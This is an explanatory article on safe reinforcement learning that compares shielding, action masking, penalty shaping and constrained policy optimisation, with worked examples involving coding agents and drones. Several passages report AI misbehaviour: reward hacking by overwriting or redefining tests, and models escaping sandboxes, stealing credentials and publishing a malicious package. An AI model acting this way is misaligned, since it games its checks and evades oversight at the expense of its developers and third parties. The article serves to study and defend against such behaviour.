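# Shielding versus penalty shaping in safe reinforcement learning

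## What is the difference between blocking an unsafe action and penalising it?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned high rewards. The method has produced game players, robot controllers and, more recently, language models that write code and operate computers. Some errors are too harmful to allow as part of learning, such as a delivery drone hitting a building. Safe reinforcement learning studies how to keep a program away from *unsafe actions*, meaning actions that the designer rules out regardless of their reward.

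A designer can block an unsafe action with a *shield*, a component outside the learning program that checks each action against a safety rule and stops or replaces those that break it. Or the designer can leave the action possible but discourage it, either by subtracting reward when the program takes it (*penalty shaping*) or by limiting how much of it is allowed during training. The results may look the same as long as the shield stays in place.

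### States, actions and rewards

For example, a language model might work as a coding agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where it can read and edit files and run commands. It receives a buggy program and a set of tests, and earns a reward of 1 if the tests pass at the end and 0 otherwise. The agent can fix the bug, or it can overwrite the tests so that they pass whatever the program does.

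At each step the agent is in some *state*, here the contents of the files and the output of the commands so far. It picks an *action*, such as editing a file. The environment moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, which in this example is 0 at every step except the last. An *episode* is one complete run, from the bug report to the final grading, and people who train language models usually call the record of an episode a *rollout*. The *return* is the total reward over the episode. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) defines it as R = Σ γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The *policy*, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

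Policy-gradient methods do this by running many episodes and then adjusting the policy's parameters to make actions from better-than-expected episodes more probable and actions from worse ones less probable. The parameters θ move along A·∇ log π(a|s), where the advantage A measures how much better the outcome was than expected. Q-learning instead keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the expected return from taking action a in state s and choosing well from then on. After each step it moves Q(s, a) towards r + γ·max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′. The policy usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks at random to keep exploring. Both methods can learn something specific about an action only after it appears in the training data.

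Neither method can distinguish a repaired program from overwritten tests if both earn a 1. Earning reward by a route the designer did not intend is called *reward hacking*, and *Steering RL Training*, a project from the MATS research mentoring programme, tested a nearly identical situation. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, wrote solutions to programming puzzles, which a function called run_tests() graded. The prompt named the function but did not mention that the model could define its own version, which would replace the real one. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. In every training run, it found the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps. The trained models hacked 79% of the evaluation problems, compared with roughly 0% for models trained with the loophole closed.

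In another 14% of cases, the model solved the puzzle correctly but still wrote its own test function. Its *attempt rate*, which is how often the policy proposes the unsafe action whether or not the action has any effect, was therefore about 93%. Blocking the action can reduce successful hacks to zero without changing the attempt rate.

### Four places to step in

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) sorts safe reinforcement learning methods into reward shaping, cost constraints and blocking at runtime. A block can act before or after the agent chooses an action, so a designer can intervene in four places.

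An *action mask* (also called a pre-shield) removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. It sets their probability to zero and rescales the others to sum to one. Suppose that in some state the policy gives 0.5 to editing the program, 0.2 to running the tests and 0.3 to overwriting them. The mask changes these to about 0.71, 0.29 and 0. The network still outputs the original probabilities, so removing the mask at that moment would restore the 0.3 for overwriting the tests. Masking works similarly in Q-learning. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes an update that takes the maximum over only the allowed actions, which excludes any reward the agent might have received for overwriting the tests.

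A *post-shield* checks each action after the policy proposes it, then either passes it on or substitutes a safe one. Control engineers call this a *safety filter*, usually when it changes a continuous quantity, such as a steering angle, only as much as safety requires. For the coding agent, the substitute can be an error message. If the agent tries to write to the test file, it gets the error, the file stays unchanged, and the agent carries on. Ordinary file permissions work this way. A mask is awkward here because the agent writes its commands as free text, and nobody can list every command that would alter a file. Masks and post-shields are both only as good as their safety rules, however the designer arrived at them.

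A penalty comes after the harm is done. For example, an agent overwrites the tests, a check detects this, and the training code reduces the agent's reward.

Safety can also be enforced in the optimiser. *Constrained policy optimisation* tracks safety costs separately from reward and seeks the highest expected return that keeps expected cost within a limit. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, write this as maximising J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d. If each act of overwriting has a cost of 1 and d is 0.01, then, ignoring discounting, the agent may cheat in one episode out of a hundred on average. The designer therefore chooses how much cheating to tolerate, whereas with a penalty the designer chooses the penalty's size and then finds out how much cheating remains.

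Designers can combine these. An *informed shield* blocks the action and also sends the learner a negative reward for having proposed it.

### Impossible, worthless or costly

A developer who claims to have fixed a shortcut may mean that it is now impossible, that taking it earns no reward, or that taking it reduces reward. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, contains examples of the first two. It runs the agent's code under a user account without permission to write the reward file or read the expected outputs, which makes those shortcuts impossible. An agent could still keep the tests from running, for instance by breaking the build, but the step then scores zero. For the third, *HACKTRACE* (2026) describes a detector that checks a model's internal states for attempted shortcuts, successful or not, as the model writes code. The detector can supply a penalty during training.

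Some arithmetic shows why it matters which of these a designer chooses. *Steering RL Training* used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a policy-gradient method in which the model attempts each problem several times (16 here) and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group average. (The usual version also divides this difference by the spread of the rewards, which doesn't change its sign.) Suppose the coding agent attempts one bug 16 times, and 2 attempts repair the program, 4 overwrite the tests and 10 fail honestly. In the table, "push" is the reward minus the group average. The last column covers a harder bug, where 4 attempts overwrite the tests and the other 12 fail honestly.

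| Overwriting the tests is... | Reward for overwriting | Push on overwriting | Push on honest repair | Push on overwriting, harder bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| possible and rewarded | 1 | +0.625 | +0.625 | +0.75 |
| possible but worth nothing | 0 | −0.125 | +0.875 | 0 |
| possible and costly | −1 | −0.875 | +1.125 | −0.75 |
| impossible (mask) | never occurs | none | +0.875 if the four attempts fail honestly instead | none |

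When the agent can sometimes fix a bug, giving overwriting zero reward is enough to discourage it, because honest repairs raise the average reward. On the harder bug, every attempt scores zero, so the algorithm has no difference in scores to learn from and any tendency to cheat remains unchanged. Cheating is also most tempting on problems like this. A penalty still discourages it there, but honest failures then score slightly above the average, so training mildly reinforces them.

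The label "penalty" is not enough to determine which row applies. *Steering RL Training* set its penalty equal to the reward for a correct solution. This seems to mean that a detected overwrite that had collected the reward would net about zero, the same as an honest failure.

A post-shield does not fit neatly into the table, because the agent still attempts the unsafe action. If an agent tries to overwrite the tests, gets an error message, then repairs the program properly and passes, blocking the write has prevented the harm but has not discouraged the attempt. GRPO gives one reward to the whole rollout, so training makes every action in it more probable, including the failed attempt to cheat.

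Agents keep trying shortcuts that bring no visible advantage. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, reports that the team had already hardened its coding environments by deleting the parts of each project's history that revealed the fix, and by cutting network access where tasks did not need it. Rollouts in the training data passed their tests 60% of the time overall. The agent tampered with the evaluation machinery in 8.25% of rollouts, and those passed only 41% of the time. These are correlations, and agents may tamper more on problems they are failing anyway. A different shortcut, retrieving a ready-made solution, still appeared to help. It occurred in 4.32% of rollouts, and those passed 72% of the time.

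Blocks also tend to stop only the specific action they target. *ImpossibleBench* (2025), which measures how readily models exploit tests, tried making the test files read-only. This stopped models from editing the tests, but they could still write code that special-cased the tested inputs, or redefine the comparison operators so that wrong answers counted as equal to right ones. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to near zero, but it also worsened performance on the ordinary version of the benchmark.

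### Safe during training and safe afterwards

A correct shield keeps the agent safe from the first action of training. Krasowski and colleagues point out that an agent trained with penalties or constraints can explore any action regardless of safety, so training can be unsafe, particularly at the start, and usually produces a safer policy without a formal guarantee. The methods they call provably safe guarantee safety during both training and operation.

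In operation, though, that guarantee covers the policy and the shield together. Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledged this when they introduced shielding to reinforcement learning. In one version of their method, the learner credits its original, unsafe proposal with the reward earned by the safe action that replaced it. An optimal policy can then include unsafe proposals, and "the agent never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions". In the other version, the learner is punished for the proposal, as with an informed shield. Even then, they write, nothing guarantees that the final policy is free of unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on in both versions.

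This leaves open how the policy behaves once the shield is gone, whether because someone removed it, configured it wrongly or moved the agent to a system that never had one. A policy shows *shield dependence* if it is less safe without its shield than a comparable policy trained without one. This could plausibly happen because a block prevents harm now but may give the policy no reason to avoid the action later. Experiments are needed to establish whether real policies behave this way and whether further training can fix it, and the choice between blocking and penalising depends largely on the results.

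How much the difference matters depends on the setting. For a robot, a crash during training is itself harmful, and an engineer who can keep the shield on for as long as the robot operates may not care what the policy would do without it. A coding agent that overwrites tests in a sealed sandbox harms nobody there, but what it learns could be dangerous once it leaves the sandbox.

That makes this a practical matter for people who build training environments in which breaking rules or seizing extra access could earn reward. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that every frontier model it tested exploited flaws in how tasks were specified, and that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially raised the rate. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that environments that are open to cheating, or impossible to solve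 without it, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. During a month-long freeze that began in April 2026, the company flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for faults including reward hacking. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large model on 80 environments they knew to be hackable. In simulated tests, the trained model broke out of its sandbox and stole credentials to get at an answer key, while the same model before that training never attacked without authorisation. These findings give builders a strong reason to address a loophole, but don't establish whether they should close it, stop rewarding its use or penalise its use.

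Blocks are sometimes missing, as in four incidents Anthropic described in a later assessment, when its models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious package to the public Python package repository and used credentials leaked from one of the 15 systems that installed it. Anthropic could not trace the biased reasoning behind that incident to a single cause in training, so there is no evidence that earlier blocking produced it. The company believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, and holds that its models should behave appropriately even when other defences fail.

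## How does a shield decide what to block, and what does it guarantee?

A shield has to block some actions that do no harm in themselves, so its designer cannot just list the harmful ones. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before the edge because once anything has visibly gone wrong, no action can save it. Designers usually write down what must never happen and describe how the environment can change from one state to the next. A program then works backwards from the bad states to find every action that could make one of them unavoidable. Computer scientists call this *shield synthesis*.

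### From a rule to a set of allowed actions

The designer writes the rule in *linear temporal logic*, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step". Alshiekh and colleagues work through the case of a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres. The formula G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100) forbids the tank to run dry or overflow. A further clause protects the valve from wear:

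G((open ∧ X closed) → (XX closed ∧ XXX closed))

If the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must stay closed for two more steps of one second each. A matching rule applies when the valve opens. Shields mostly enforce *safety properties*, which are rules whose violations can always be detected after a finite number of steps. "The drone eventually delivers its parcel" is not a safety property, because the drone could still deliver the parcel after any finite delay.

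The shield also needs a model of the environment, but the model only has to include what matters for the rule. For the tank, the model specifies that water flows in at 1 to 2 litres a second when the valve is open and flows out at 0 to 1 litre a second. It leaves out the heater's energy use, which is what the agent is learning to reduce. The model can be crude, and it can allow behaviour that the real tank can't produce, but it must allow everything the real tank can do.

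A program then combines the rule and the model into a *safety game*, which for the tank has 602 states. The agent picks actions, and an imaginary opponent picks the worst outcome that the model allows. The *winning region* is the set of states from which the agent can keep to the rule forever, whatever the opponent does. The shield allows an action only if all its possible outcomes lie in that region. For the tank, the valve may not open when the level is above 93 litres. Once open, it must stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres while nothing flows out, so 94 litres could become 100.

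A smaller example shows how the program finds the winning region. A drone is in a row of five cells, numbered from west to east, with a building in cell 5. At each step the drone can fly one cell west, hover, or fly one cell east, except that it can't fly west from cell 1. A gust may then push it east, by one cell if it started the step in cells 1 to 3, or by two if it started in cell 4, where the street narrows.

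The program starts with a danger set that contains only cell 5, and adds every cell where every available action could lead into the set. It adds cell 4 because, even if the drone flies west, a gust can carry it from cell 3 into the building. It leaves out cell 3 because flying west from there takes the drone to cell 2 or, with a gust, back to cell 3. Cells 1 and 2 don't qualify either, so the program stops, and cells 1 to 3 are the winning region. The shield will stop the drone from hovering in cell 3 or flying east from cell 2, although neither move could hit the building on that step. Koenighofer and colleagues note that the calculation time grows only in proportion to the size of the model.

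Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded agent that starts in the winning region of such a game never breaks the rule, as long as the environment does only what the model allows. The agent also never reaches a *deadlock*, a state in which the shield allows no action, because every state in the winning region has at least one action that stays inside it. The shield blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, taking it would create a chance of breaking the rule, whatever the agent did afterwards. A vaguer model fits more environments, so it leads the shield to block more actions, including some that may be safe in the real environment.

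Designers can use the imaginary opponent to cover behaviour they cannot predict. In one demonstration, Koenighofer and colleagues modelled a second drone as if it were trying to ram the first. The shielded learner never collided during training. The unshielded learner eventually reached a similar reward, but only after many collisions and much more training.

### Allowing a little risk

Planning for the worst case breaks down when the worst case is always possible. If any sensor might fail at any moment, the opponent can always win and there may be no winning region. A *probabilistic shield* instead blocks an action when its risk is above a threshold ε. The risk is the probability of reaching an unsafe state within the next h steps, assuming that the agent takes the action now and then behaves as safely as it can:

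risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · m(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. P is the probability of reaching each one, and m(s′) is the lowest probability of disaster that any policy could achieve from there in the remaining h − 1 steps. The limit on steps matters because even a tiny risk at each step makes disaster nearly certain over an endless run. Koenighofer and colleagues suggest basing the limit on the mission length or battery life.

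Suppose each gust in the five-cell row has probability 0.1. In cell 4, the drone's best option is to fly west, which ends in a crash with probability 0.1 and otherwise brings it to safety, so m(4) = 0.1. Hovering in cell 3 leads to cell 4 only in a gust, so its risk is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Flying east from cell 3 leads to cell 4 in calm air and into the building in a gust, so its risk is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19. The table compares the absolute shield with a probabilistic one with a threshold of 0.05 that looks at least two steps ahead.

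| Cell | Action | Ends in (calm / gust) | Absolute shield | Risk | Shield with ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | hover | 2 / 3 | allows | 0 | allows |
| 2 | east | 3 / 4 | blocks | 0.01 | allows |
| 3 | west | 2 / 3 | allows | 0 | allows |
| 3 | hover | 3 / 4 | blocks | 0.01 | allows |
| 3 | east | 4 / 5 | blocks | 0.19 | blocks |
| 4 | west | 3 / 5 | drone never gets here | 0.10 | over the threshold |

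The last row shows a deadlock. The probabilistic shield lets the drone hover in cell 3, so a gust can carry it into cell 4, where even the safest action's risk is over the threshold. The designer needs a fallback for such states. Koenighofer and colleagues suggest a fixed emergency action, such as landing, or the least risky action available. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes software whose action mask automatically falls back to the least risky action, so in cell 4 the drone would fly west.

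The threshold also applies to each decision separately, so a 5% threshold does not limit the whole mission's chance of failure to 5%. A drone that keeps hovering in cell 3 runs a 1% risk each time, and the shield allows it each time. After six hovers the total risk is about 5.9%, above the threshold, and after twenty it is about 18%. Koenighofer and colleagues knowingly accept this flaw. A shield could keep count of the risks already taken, but such shields are hard to compute, and they restrict an agent because of dangers it has already escaped. A shield could also ban every action that would be too risky if repeated, but this can leave some environments with no allowed actions, even where safe policies exist.

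A shield that allows some risk can outperform one that allows none. In another demonstration by Koenighofer and colleagues, a drone delivered parcels among buildings, with a 5% chance at each step that wind would push it off course. With ε = 0, the drone took a long detour around a building. With ε at 0.03 or 0.05, it flew between the buildings, keeping a little further from the walls than an unshielded drone. With either of these settings, it learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded drone and the drone with ε = 0.

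### Masking, replacing and projecting

A shield must not only tell safe actions from unsafe ones but also handle the unsafe ones. Suppose a car can steer anywhere from −30° to 30°, only −10° to 10° is currently safe, and the policy proposes 24°.

*Action replacement* discards the proposed action and executes a safe one, such as a random angle between −10° and 10° or the angle a separate failsafe controller chooses, perhaps straight ahead. Alshiekh and colleagues let the policy rank several actions, and the shield executes the first safe one. *Action projection* executes the safe action nearest to the proposal, here 10°. Engineers often do this with a *control barrier function*, which limits how fast the system may approach the edge of the safe region. Another method is *model predictive control*, which searches for a sequence of future actions that ends somewhere known to be safe.

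Masking is simple when the policy chooses from a list, because the mask deletes the unsafe actions. With a continuous range, Krasowski and colleagues squeeze the whole range into the safe part. In the steering example, this changes 24° to 8°, but it also changes 9°, which was already safe, to 3°. Their method needs the full range and the safe range to be boxes with the same centre, which often means giving up some safe actions.

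Krasowski and colleagues tested all three approaches on two simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, and stabilizing a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, with random disturbances. They used five learning algorithms and trained each combination ten times from different random starting points. The three approaches shared one precomputed set of safe states, so differences in results came from how each changed the actions.

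No shielded agent broke the safety rule, in training or afterwards. Without a shield, three of the five algorithms produced quadrotor policies with violation rates of 0.94 to 0.96 after training. A fourth, PPO choosing from a list of actions, ended training with no violations at all. (PPO, short for proximal policy optimisation, is a widely used policy-gradient method.)

On the quadrotor, random replacement earned the highest reward averaged over the algorithms and intervened much less often than projection. With the soft actor-critic (SAC) algorithm, projection changed 52% of the trained policy's actions, while replacement changed only 5%. Krasowski and colleagues point out that projection puts the system at the edge of what is safe, which tends to leave fewer safe actions at the next step. Small rounding errors there can also make the search for the nearest safe action fail, so projection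 needs a backup.

The ranking varied by algorithm. Masking did best with TD3, and projection beat random replacement with the continuous version of PPO. The tasks were small, with two state variables for the pendulum and six for the quadrotor, and the method for checking actions requires too much computation in much larger systems. Krasowski and colleagues recommend replacement for continuous actions, unless the engineer already has a control barrier function or a predictive controller. They find masking easy to use and effective when the policy picks from a list of actions.

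The feedback the learner received about interventions also affected the results. Adding a penalty whenever the shield intervened, called an informed shield, gave the best average results for both replacement and projection. With continuous PPO and random replacement, the penalty reduced interventions after training from 23% of steps to 10% and raised the average reward from −0.39 to −0.28. Training on the replacement action as if the policy had chosen it left PPO with a reward of −0.43 and interventions at 86% of steps. PPO assumes that its training data come from its current policy, but the replacement actions come from the shield.

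### Can the policy still learn the best safe behaviour?

Many researchers have suspected that overriding an agent's actions limits how good it can become. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that it need not. They start from the largest set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever with certainty, which is the winning region under another name. In each state s of that set, A_safe(s) contains the actions that are sure to keep the agent inside it. They call a safety filter φ *perfect* if it meets two conditions:

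1. φ(s, a) is in A_safe(s), whatever action a the policy proposes.
2. φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already in A_safe(s).

The first condition means the filter prevents every violation, and the second means it intervenes only when necessary. The theorem also assumes that every episode starts in the safe set, rewards are bounded, and neither the environment nor the filter changes over time.

Under these assumptions, training never leaves the safe set. Any algorithm that is sure to converge in ordinary environments of this type also converges with the filter in place. The third conclusion concerns the quality of the result. If training finds a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best possible in the filtered environment (ε is now a gap in return, not a risk), then that policy, run through the same filter, satisfies

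V_filtered(s) ≥ V*_safe(s) − ε

where V*_safe(s) is the highest expected return that any perfectly safe policy could earn from state s. As training improves and ε shrinks, the filtered policy approaches the best safe one.

To the learner, the filter is part of the environment. The first condition ensures that every proposal has the effect of some safe action, and the second ensures that the policy can still take any safe action by proposing it. Policies in the filtered environment can therefore earn the same returns as safe policies in the real one. Alshiekh and colleagues had already argued in 2018 that learning converges, provided that the learner can see the shield's internal state and the rule for choosing replacements stays fixed. Oh and colleagues add that the agent converges to the best safe behaviour.

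Real filters often fail the second condition. Suppose the gusts in cell 4 of the drone's row actually push it only one cell. The drone could then enter cell 4 and always get out by flying west, and the best safe route might pass through it. A shield built on the more pessimistic model would block cell 4, so the drone would never find that route. The theorem also doesn't cover how fast the agent learns. And if an unsafe shortcut yields more reward than any safe route, a filtered agent will collect less reward than one that takes the shortcut.

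Oh and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of safe-learning tasks. The car had to reach a goal without hitting pillars or, in a second task, circle quickly inside a square wall. There were more than 40 observed variables, too many to compute an exact filter, so they trained neural networks to approximate one. One filter relied on a network's estimate of whether the car was safe. It allowed some violations, but fewer than the same learner had without a filter. The other filter simulated each proposed action followed by an emergency manoeuvre, and accepted the action only if the car could come to a safe stop. It had no violations in five training runs on each task. With either filter, the learner matched or beat the unfiltered learner's final return. Neither filter is perfect in the theorem's sense, so these results show that the method can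 work in practice more than they test the theorem.

### What the guarantees rest on

All these guarantees hold only while the environment behaves as the model allows. Alshiekh and colleagues build this into the safety game: if the environment ever does something the model rules out, the agent counts as having won from then on, and the shield no longer protects anything. In cell 3 of the drone's row, the absolute shield allows only flying west. If a gust there could in fact push the drone two cells, that move could land it in cell 4.

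A shield also needs correct information about the system's current state. Alshiekh and colleagues shielded an agent playing the Atari submarine game Seaquest, with rules about when to surface for oxygen. The agent received only the screen image, while the shield read the oxygen level, depth and number of rescued divers directly from the simulator. Robots can't read their state from a simulator, and Koenighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep a system out of states marked "collision" but cannot make sure that a camera recognises an obstacle.

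Writing a model used to require expertise in formal verification, and connecting the shield to a learning program required custom code. TempestPy, a Python library by Pranger and Könighofer, removes much of that work. The user supplies a model, a threshold and a query such as Pmin=? [F<=15 "unsafe"], which returns the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps. The library computes the risks and wraps the shield around a standard training environment. A companion tool generates the models for grid worlds automatically, so the model and the environment always match.

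In one of these worlds, the agent crossed slippery ground beside lava, with shields that allowed a risk of 1% or 0.1%. The shielded agents earned high rewards early and seldom fell into the lava. Unshielded agents also reached a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. Outside grid worlds, users still have to write the model and a function that translates observations into the model's states. TempestPy also stores every state individually, which limits it to small problems. Leaving out features that don't affect safety makes the model smaller. Koenighofer and colleagues report that the most advanced shielding methods can handle billions of states, but expect real applications to need far more.

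Probabilistic shields normally need exact probabilities, which designers rarely have. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate them while the agent trains. Their method counts how often each action leads to each outcome, and some versions turn the counts into ranges that narrow as data come in. It periodically recomputes the shield from the latest estimates. Suppose an action's risk lies somewhere between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%. A *robust* shield uses the 30% figure and blocks the action, but the agent may then never gather the data that would show the action to be safe. An *optimistic* shield allows the action so that the agent can learn from it, at a risk that may be as high as 30%.

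This weakens the guarantee. In the most careful version, the ranges contain all the true probabilities only with a chosen level of confidence. Brorholt and colleagues also assume that the designer knows which outcomes are possible and needs to learn only how likely they are. If the designer has overlooked an outcome, collecting more data will not add it to the shield.

A perfect model does not help if the rule is incomplete, as the ban on editing test files was in *ImpossibleBench*. Sometimes the designer cannot write the full rule in advance, for instance when a robot discovers obstacles as it explores a building. For this case, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, prepare a separate shield for each possible obstacle. Preparing one for every combination would be impractical, because 20 possible obstacles give about a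 million combinations. When the robot sees which obstacles are present, the program combines their shields and keeps only the actions that all of them allow.

Combining shields can create new deadlocks. At a junction, one shield may allow only a left turn and another only a right turn, so together they allow nothing. The program then treats the junction as unsafe and works backwards again, blocking the actions that lead to it. The robot also treats everything beyond the range of its sensors as unsafe, and it keeps using its old shield until a new one covers its current position. In the experiments by Corsi and colleagues, the robot always stayed safe. Preparing the shields took a few minutes, and each update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds, up to five times faster than computing a new shield from scratch. That is fast enough for a slow robot but not for a car in traffic.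 The designer still has to list the possible obstacles beforehand and supply a correct model of how the robot moves.

None of this work removes the need to keep the shield on after training. The theorem of Oh and colleagues covers a policy only while it runs through the same filter as in training. With that filter on, proposing action a earns r(s, φ(s, a)), the reward for the action the filter lets through. A policy can therefore be optimal in the theorem's sense and still propose steering 24° every time, relying on the filter to change it to 10°.

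## How do penalties and constrained policy optimisation discourage unsafe actions?

A designer who relies on a penalty has to work out how large it must be, because if it is too small, the agent will still take unsafe actions that increase its total reward. In constrained policy optimisation, the designer sets a limit on average cost, and the training algorithm helps determine how heavily to penalise unsafe actions.

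### How large must a penalty be?

Suppose an honest attempt by the coding agent passes the tests with probability 0.35 and then earns 1, while overwriting the tests always earns 1. After each episode, a detector looks for overwriting. It catches a real case with probability q and wrongly flags honest work with probability f. Each flag subtracts L from the reward, but the agent keeps whatever it earned from the tests. On average, honest work earns 0.35 − fL and overwriting earns 1 − qL. Overwriting stops paying when

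L > 0.65 / (q − f)

The 0.65 is what the agent gains by cheating, and q − f is how much more often the detector flags cheating than honest work. With q = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the penalty L must exceed about 0.81. If f is at least as large as q, no penalty deters cheating, because raising L lowers an honest agent's expected reward at least as much as a cheating agent's.

| Chance that honest work succeeds | q | f | L must exceed | Average reward for honest work at that L |
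|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.63 | 0.19 |
| 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 6.5 | −0.30 |
| 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.1 | no penalty works | – |
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.19 | −0.07 |

False alarms also limit how large a useful penalty can be. When q is only 0.2, a penalty large enough to deter cheating makes the average reward for honest work negative. The agent will then give up on the bug if doing so earns 0 and never triggers a flag. With the better detector in the top row, honest work stays worthwhile until L reaches 3.5.

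The last row shows that the same penalty can work on one bug and fail on another. A penalty equal to the reward for a correct solution, as in *Steering RL Training*, would deter cheating here when honest work succeeds 35% of the time, but not when it succeeds 5% of the time. The calculation assumes q is fixed, but an agent may learn ways of cheating that the detector misses.

### When the harm comes later

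The coding agent receives its penalty for cheating at the end of a short episode. But the car heading for a cliff passes the last point where braking could save it well before it falls, so discounting shrinks the penalty for falling. Suppose that driving past this point gains the car a reward of 1, and that it falls 50 steps later and receives a penalty p. When the car decides whether to brake, the penalty counts for only γ⁵⁰p, where γ is the discount factor. For braking to be the better choice, p must exceed about 1.7 if γ is 0.99 and about 194 if γ is 0.9.

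*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that a large enough finite penalty makes every optimal policy for the penalised task avoid failure from any state where failure is avoidable. The two main conditions are that the environment is deterministic and that there is an upper bound on the time between the point of no return and the failure. These policies also earn as much as the best safe policy, and raising the penalty further does not change this.

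The states from which failure is avoidable are the winning region from the previous section, but without the imaginary opponent. Oh and colleagues showed that a perfect safety filter also leads to the best safe return. But with a large enough penalty, the optimal policy avoids failure without needing a filter afterwards.

The theorem describes the optimal policy and does not guarantee safety while the agent is still learning. Massiani and colleagues add that designers often can't compute the threshold, and that an arbitrarily large penalty can make exploration worse or the numerical problem harder to solve. They expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice.

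### A penalty that cancels itself

One well-known way of adding rewards cannot serve as a safety penalty at all. *Potential-based shaping* gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the following to the reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Designers use potential-based reward shaping to speed up learning, for instance by assigning higher potential to states closer to a robot's goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that this shaping never changes which policy is optimal.

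To see why, suppose the coding agent's state has potential −5 once it has overwritten the tests and 0 before that. The potential is also 0 when the episode ends, and there is no discounting. Overwriting the tests subtracts 5 from the agent's reward, but ending the episode takes the potential from −5 back to 0, which adds 5. In general, the potentials of all the intermediate states cancel, so the additions over a whole episode sum to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, whatever the agent does.

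Designers can build such a refund by accident, for example by deducting 5 points when a robot enters a forbidden area and returning them when it leaves. Ng and colleagues also proved, as a converse, that any other kind of added reward may change the optimal policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. Shaping that aims only to speed up learning should avoid that risk, but a safety penalty has to change the optimal policy whenever the unsafe action would otherwise be optimal.

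Potential-based shaping can still influence early behaviour. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora shows that a learner given these extra rewards makes the same updates as one that starts with different Q-values. Giving a state a low potential is therefore like starting with a low estimate of its value, which experience can later revise.

### Letting the algorithm set the penalty

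Constrained policy optimisation works on a *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP). This has the usual states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, plus one or more cost functions c(s, a), each with a limit d. The expected total cost of a policy π, which must stay within d, is

J_c(π) = E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)]

For a small problem with a known model, a designer can use linear programming to find the best policy within the cost limits. The program solves for how often the policy takes each action in each state. This works because total reward and total cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies. The best policy may require the agent to choose randomly between actions.

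Larger problems need a learning algorithm, and many use the *Lagrangian*:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

Here J(π) is again the expected return, and the *multiplier* λ is a price on safety cost. For any fixed λ, maximising the Lagrangian is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc, which is penalty shaping with a penalty of λ per unit of cost. A *Lagrangian method* also adjusts λ as training goes on. Kushwaha and colleagues give the update as

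λ ← λ + α(J_c(π) − d)

where α is a step size and λ may not fall below zero. The price rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy is within it.

Suppose the coding agent may overwrite tests in 1% of episodes, so d = 0.01, and let α = 0.1. Suppose also that the detector is perfect and that the agent fully learns whichever behaviour has the highest penalised reward before each update of λ. Cheating still gains 0.65. λ starts at 0, so the agent cheats in every episode, and each update raises λ by 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099. After seven rounds λ is 0.693 and the agent stops cheating. It now overwrites tests less often than the limit allows, so λ falls by 0.001 per round until it drops below 0.65, when the agent cheats again. One round of cheating raises λ by 0.099, and 99 rounds without cheating follow.

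From then on, the agent cheats in exactly 1% of rounds on average, as the designer asked, but only after cheating for seven rounds in a row. It keeps to that average by switching between always cheating and never cheating, rather than learning a policy that cheats 1% of the time.

Imperfect detectors also cause problems here. If the detector wrongly flags 10% of honest work, even an honest agent has a measured cost of 0.1, so no policy can meet a limit of 0.01 and λ keeps rising indefinitely. With q = 0.9, the designer could allow 1% cheating by raising the limit to 0.108, but would need to know the false-alarm rate precisely. If the rate were actually 9%, the same limit would allow the agent to cheat more than 2% of the time.

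### Why training may never settle

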